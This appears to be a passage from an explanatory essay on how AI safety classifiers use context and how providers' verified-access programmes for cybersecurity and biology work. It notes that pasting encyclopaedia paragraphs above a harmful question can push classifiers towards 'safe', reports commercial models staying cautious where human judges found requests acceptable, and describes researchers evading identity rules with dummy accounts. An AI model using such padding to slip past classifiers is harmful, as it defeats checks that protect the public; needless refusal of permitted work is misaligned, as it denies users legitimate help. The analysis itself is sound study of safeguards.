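About 14 percent of the verdicts on 1,569 harmless requests changed, but two thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. Encyclopaedia text seems to push classifiers towards a "safe" verdict whether or not the request is harmless. An attacker could exploit this by pasting a few paragraphs of it above a harmful question.

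A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes, and randomly chosen passages caused changes too. Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents made verdicts on requests more stable for three of the five, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes.

Alloula and colleagues, by contrast, found that irrelevant context did not notably reduce accuracy. They added only short explanations of a term or event, while She and colleagues added passages of at least 1,000 characters each. The amount of text may explain why the results differ, although She and colleagues found that passages beyond the first had little effect. The two studies also used different models and measures.

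### Where an agent's command runs

An agent that deletes a database on a test machine may be doing what its user wants, but the same command on a hospital's live server could destroy patient records. Similarly, a scan for open network ports is routine on a company's own computers but may be the start of an attack when run on someone else's.

The command often contains a clue about its target, such as a machine called "test-db". But somebody may have pointed that name at the live database by mistake. If earlier messages describe the machine, a classifier that reads them can take the description into account, but it can't verify the description from the conversation.

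A provider's approval of a user doesn't establish that everything the user asks the model to do is authorised. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme gives reviewed customers access to more capable cybersecurity models, but OpenAI warns that this approval "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". An approved penetration tester could therefore have permission to use the model but not to access a particular server.

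OpenAI tells developers to check each of an agent's proposed actions against the approved scope before running it. Their software should refuse unauthorised actions, ask a person about ambiguous or risky ones, and stop if no review is available. OpenAI also recommends separate limits on the files and networks the agent can reach.

Those limits are more dependable than classifying the command. If the agent's computer can connect only to three test machines, a scan of a stranger's server will fail even if the agent mistakes it for one of them. The developer can enforce these limits, while the provider usually has only a description of them. However, they don't protect against a developer who wants to attack the stranger.

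### Contextual integrity and CASE-Bench

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, helps explain why setting matters. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which it occurs. A family doctor may properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but sending the same diagnosis to the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine.

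The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. The painkiller question involves the same type of information in the hospital tool and the children's app, but the recipient and the terms are different, so an answer can be appropriate in one product but not in the other.

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tests AI safety judgments by pairing requests that look harmful on their own with formal descriptions of settings. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, it contains 450 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe context, for 900 items. About 21 people judged each item, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer.

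Context had a large effect on the human judgments (Sun and colleagues report p < 0.0001). The one exception was the category of crimes involving children, which the researchers label as unsafe in every context, according to BriansIDP's *CASE-Bench* repository.

Seven language models then judged the same items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human majority most often, at 89.5 percent, and GPT-4o least often, at 77.8 percent. A model that ignored context would give both versions of a request the same verdict, so it would score exactly 50 percent if the human majority changed its verdict for every request. The human verdicts didn't always change, so such a model would score somewhat higher, but the best models were probably using the descriptions.

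The commercial models disagreed with people most noticeably in safe contexts, where they tended to stay cautious after reading a description that had satisfied most of the human judges. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current products.

The CASE-Bench results look more encouraging than those of Alloula and colleagues, but CASE-Bench supplies facts about a situation, while Alloula and colleagues' changed policies contradicted rules that the models had learned in training. Alloula and colleagues also tested adding facts. Short explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06 on 194 prompts with recent slang or events, and the judges changed their verdicts more often when the words were unfamiliar. Models may therefore accept new information fairly readily unless it conflicts with something they have learned firmly.

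Newer benchmarks extend the idea. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* contains 14,000 scenarios, with and without details about the user. *MTMCS-Bench*, by Liu, Kim and colleagues, pairs safe and unsafe conversations about images, because the same picture can serve a harmless purpose or an exploitative one. In some of the conversations, the harmful purpose emerges only gradually.

Contextual integrity works best where people agree on the norms. Most people would accept that a poison unit needs dosage figures, but the annotators in the study of reclaimed slurs disagreed even about posts aimed at their own group. Even if a classifier had a full description of the speaker and audience, its developers would still have to choose whose norms it should apply.

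Benchmarks of this kind also treat every description of the setting as true, so a model could accept every description without checking it and still get a perfect score on CASE-Bench.

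## Verified identity and age as added evidence

A conversation can't prove who the user is or that their description of the setting is true, so some providers look for evidence outside it. The security tester who pasted in a hospital's letter could also give the provider her passport, her employer's registration number and a record of her past work. Under verified access, a provider that accepts this evidence loosens the safeguards on her account.

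Identity checks are better evidence than a typed claim because they are harder to fake. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask for working exploits is malicious, and the checks pass 90 percent of the honest people and 5 percent of the malicious ones. About 1 in 18,000 of those who pass is then malicious. In the earlier example, the share was still about 1 in 1,200 among people who mentioned a professional reason. If a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad as a needless block, then under the cost rule the system should answer the verified group and block the group that only mentioned a professional reason.

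In 2025, Anthropic already let some people use models without its classifiers' restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run formal programmes with application forms and several levels of access.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026. According to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company aimed to reduce the friction that restrictions had caused for good-faith security work. Approved users still couldn't use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems destructively or without permission.

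In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, GPT-5.5 declined to demonstrate a published security flaw for an ordinary user but gave an approved user a working exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

OpenAI then asked for the exploit to run a command on a live website. GPT-5.5 declined, even for an approved user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less often, wrote the attack and tested it on the demonstration server. The request included a web address but nothing from the site's owner, so OpenAI's approval of the user had to substitute for the owner's permission.

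OpenAI launched Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, in May and added two tiers on August 10, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Members of Daybreak Red can also do offensive work in authorised tests, according to The Stack. The table shows which models OpenAI says refuse less under each tier.

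| Model | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
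| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so independent researchers gain nothing from verification when using OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue users of Astra.

An individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. For Daybreak, one of the two must be a physical security key. OpenAI evaluates organisations on factors such as their security work, their intended use and their ability to strengthen the wider field. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

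Daybreak is off by default, so approved users have to switch it on. Even then, OpenAI may block a request that looks offensive or "too ambiguous to safely complete". OpenAI also forbids customers from building Daybreak into products for other people.

### Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers

Anthropic first limited its Mythos models to partners in Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. The launch partners included Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to the announcement quoted in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*. A separate Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models.

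On October 6, 2026, Anthropic replaced that single level of access with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The table gives the terms as Anthropic described them in early December.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
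| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual bug hunter on a paid plan can therefore apply to use Mythos, a model that only a small group of partners had in June. But Defense Access doesn't cover penetration testing or exploit development, so an independent tester who gets the model still can't use it for her main job.

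Individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must show that the company runs a security programme and that the team has relevant experience, for example with certificates, published research or a redacted test report. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

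Testing firms can instead offer an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a software flaw. A small firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide recent evidence of client work. Anthropic prefers public registries to screenshots and LinkedIn profiles, which an applicant can easily fake or embellish.

Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic (2026) told an applicant by email that it blocks ransomware development regardless of a customer's status. Approval also doesn't cover work for clients, which requires a separate application for each service.

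### Waiting times and refusals

In spring 2026, Claude blocked a security researcher, who then applied to Anthropic and got approval three hours later, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The newsletter inferred that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organisation. That is plausible, but one fast approval is little evidence of how other applicants fared.

Anthropic's targets for review times have changed several times. In July, it aimed to decide within two business days. When the three tiers opened in October, it allowed seven. By December, the target for Defense Access was back to two days, while Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. Anthropic doesn't list actual waiting times beside these targets.

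The two companies' programme guides also don't include the number of applications received, approved or refused, so readers can't tell whether a two-day wait usually ends in approval.

Anthropic says it may turn down an organisation that it cannot verify or whose main business falls outside defence. It also considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities or a government could compel access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days and keeps any lower tier that Anthropic has approved. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in collaboration with the US government.

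OpenAI gives individuals less help when identity verification fails. Its support staff can't override the decision or describe the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may not know whether to replace a document, correct a name or give up.

OpenAI's own verification system has failed too. The company fixed a technical error, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised. The account owners had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. In its apology, OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether the system had approved people it should have rejected.

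### Access for biologists

Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen Anthropic's biology safeguards, which require different evidence because a certified penetration tester has no obvious reason to modify a biological virus.

Anthropic built its biology programme more slowly. When it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it acknowledged that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month, it reported that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, to use Mythos-class models in the life sciences. The programme was still invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

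Anthropic now calls it the Life Sciences Verification Program and says it gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with safeguards that permit more biology work.

OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and requires a research purpose "consistent with the applicant’s institutional mission". A vaccine institute studying a virus would meet that condition more easily than a software company. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI limits access to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

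### What an approved account leaves open

Each check supports a narrower conclusion than "this request is safe".

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | A real person matched the document | Who is using the account today |
| Business registration | The organisation exists | What a particular employee intends |
| Certificates or published research | The applicant has relevant skills | Whether they will use them lawfully |
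| A promise that tests are authorised | The organisation accepts the rule | Whether the owner of this server agreed |
| A physical security key | Someone with the key signed in | The purpose of the request |

Approving an organisation can also give access to people nobody has checked individually. On Anthropic's Team plans, for example, Defense Access applies to every user, but Enterprise customers can restrict it to particular roles.

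Stolen accounts can undo much of the benefit of verification. In the example at the start of this section, about 1 in 18,000 verified people was malicious. If thieves sent 1 in 5,000 of the verified group's requests, the malicious share would rise to about 1 in 3,900, too high to justify answering the requests under the same cost rule. This risk is a good reason for the providers' strict account security, on top of the monitoring for stolen credentials described earlier. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys every seven days, and on December 15, 2026 it will stop allowing static keys in that tier.

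None of this helps when a verified employee misuses their own account. OpenAI ties each approval to a particular person or service, and to a specific project, model and product. This limits where the employee can use the looser safeguards, but not which servers they can target. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of GPT-5.5 that wider access requires more confidence about the user, the systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Identity checks mainly address the first of these.

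#### Scientists with real affiliations

In biology, even an affiliation can be hard to interpret. *Anthropic report*, an article by the physician Céline Gounder (2026), describes the five cases of possible weapons-related research behind the September reports of scientists misusing Claude. Anthropic published the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In one, a group tied to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily or cause more harm. In another, a scientist spent weeks trying to adapt H5N1 bird flu to spread between people.

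A real university post and a list of publications would help such people pass an identity check. A provider could also make the opposite mistake and treat a military affiliation as proof of a weapons programme. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, pointed out to Gounder that the US military studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. Before judging, he would look at publications, funding, the institution's ties and evidence about the country's weapons programme. He didn't think the five cases established a link to a weapons programme.

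Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 biological research efforts, most of which it judged to be ordinary civilian science. So even when Anthropic believed it knew what kind of institution was behind the work, the affiliation alone didn't show what the work was for.

Some of the researchers in the report used dummy accounts, intermediaries or software that hides a user's location. Koblentz thought this could indicate secrecy, or just that the scientists wanted to use the best available tools. These workarounds also show that identity rules can deny a person official access to a model without preventing them from using it.

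### Nationality in June 2026

On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic therefore needed to know whether each user was a foreign national, and it could not establish that from prompts.

The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. It also took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

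Today's verification programmes would solve only part of this problem. Anthropic accepts a driver's licence as identification, but a foreign resident can hold one. A company's registration number does not show its employees' citizenship. To enforce such an order without a general shutdown, Anthropic would have needed proof of nationality from every user in advance, even for ordinary requests such as a packing list.

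After the government gave its approval on June 26, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a short list of known customers, all US organisations, before Fable 5 returned to the public. This suggests that verification can shorten an interruption for a few organisations, although the decision depended on the government as well as on Anthropic's records.

Nationality would also have been weak evidence of intent. A perfect nationality check would have cut off a foreign nurse at an American hospital and admitted an American criminal. Both decisions would have enforced the order correctly, but enforcing the order is a different task from finding harmful requests.

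### Estimating a user's age

Cybersecurity programmes can check an applicant's age from an identity document. OpenAI rejects any applicant whose identity check shows they are under 18, however skilled they are. Ordinary ChatGPT users don't have to show a document, so OpenAI estimates their age instead.

OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system based its predictions on how long an account had existed, when its owner was usually active, how they used ChatGPT over time and the age they had given. If it predicted that a user was under 18, ChatGPT applied stricter limits to content such as graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual or violent role play. An adult misclassified as under 18 could restore full access by confirming their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity verification company.

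Age prediction has an advantage over detecting rare harms because teenagers are common. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system identifies 90 of them but misclassifies 5 percent of adults. It would put 135 people in the restricted group, 45 of them adults. Two thirds of its predictions of "minor" would be right, compared with 9 percent precision in the earlier example of a rare harm. The other 10 minors would still get the adult version. Actual results depend on the system's error rates and the share of users who are minors.

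Complaints reveal only the error of mistaking adults for minors, because those adults have a reason to report losing access to part of the product. Teenagers who get the adult version have a reason to keep quiet. To measure how many minors the system misses, OpenAI or an independent tester needs a sample of users whose ages it knows from another source.

A correct age is also poor evidence that an adult's request is safe. If an adult asks how much of a painkiller is lethal, their age doesn't show whether they are a nurse, a novelist or someone in crisis. Age can still justify a stricter default for children.

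### Privacy and the people left out

Verification requires people to give up information even if they have done nothing wrong. An individual may have to hand over a passport and a live image of their face, and a testing firm may have to share redacted reports about a client's weaknesses. A breach of those records could help the attackers the programme is meant to stop.

Many participants also have to let the provider keep their conversations. Anthropic's early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic still requires retention by default, to detect misuse by people who have passed the checks. It now exempts organisations that are already exempt from retention on its Fable or Mythos models, and plans to let other eligible customers store the data themselves. OpenAI approves zero retention separately.

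Anthropic's argument for retention is somewhat persuasive, since looser classifiers leave more to later monitoring. Retention also means that a defender who gives up privacy to get approved may lose more of it afterwards.

The rules are hardest on people without institutional backing. An independent penetration tester can't apply for either company's offensive tier. A student may have the skills but no certificates or client work, and students under 18 can't get Daybreak. It also isn't available in every region, and some people have no document that a provider accepts. Others may not be able to afford a paid plan and a security key.

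Access has widened in some respects. Earlier in the programme, the support forum for the coding tool Cursor told a user that only enterprise teams could get Anthropic's verification (*Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*). Individuals can now apply, and Anthropic accepts applications through some third-party tools. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidies to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations, which reduce the price but don't help applicants who lack a passport.

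Anthropic also replies that developers don't need verification for everyday secure development, because its public models can review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. OpenAI expects to widen access as its identity checks and monitoring improve.

But better checks can make things worse for people who remain unverified. In the example at the start of this section, the checks rejected 10 percent of honest people and 95 percent of malicious ones. If everyone applied, about 1 in 106 of those rejected would be malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the programme existed. If a harmful answer is only 500 times as bad as a needless block, the provider would have answered all 1,000 people before the programme, but would now block everyone the checks rejected, including about 100 honest people.

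Many honest users never apply for verification, so an unverified request is less suspicious than a rejected application. But if most professionals became verified, a student's unverified request would look riskier even though nothing about the student had changed.
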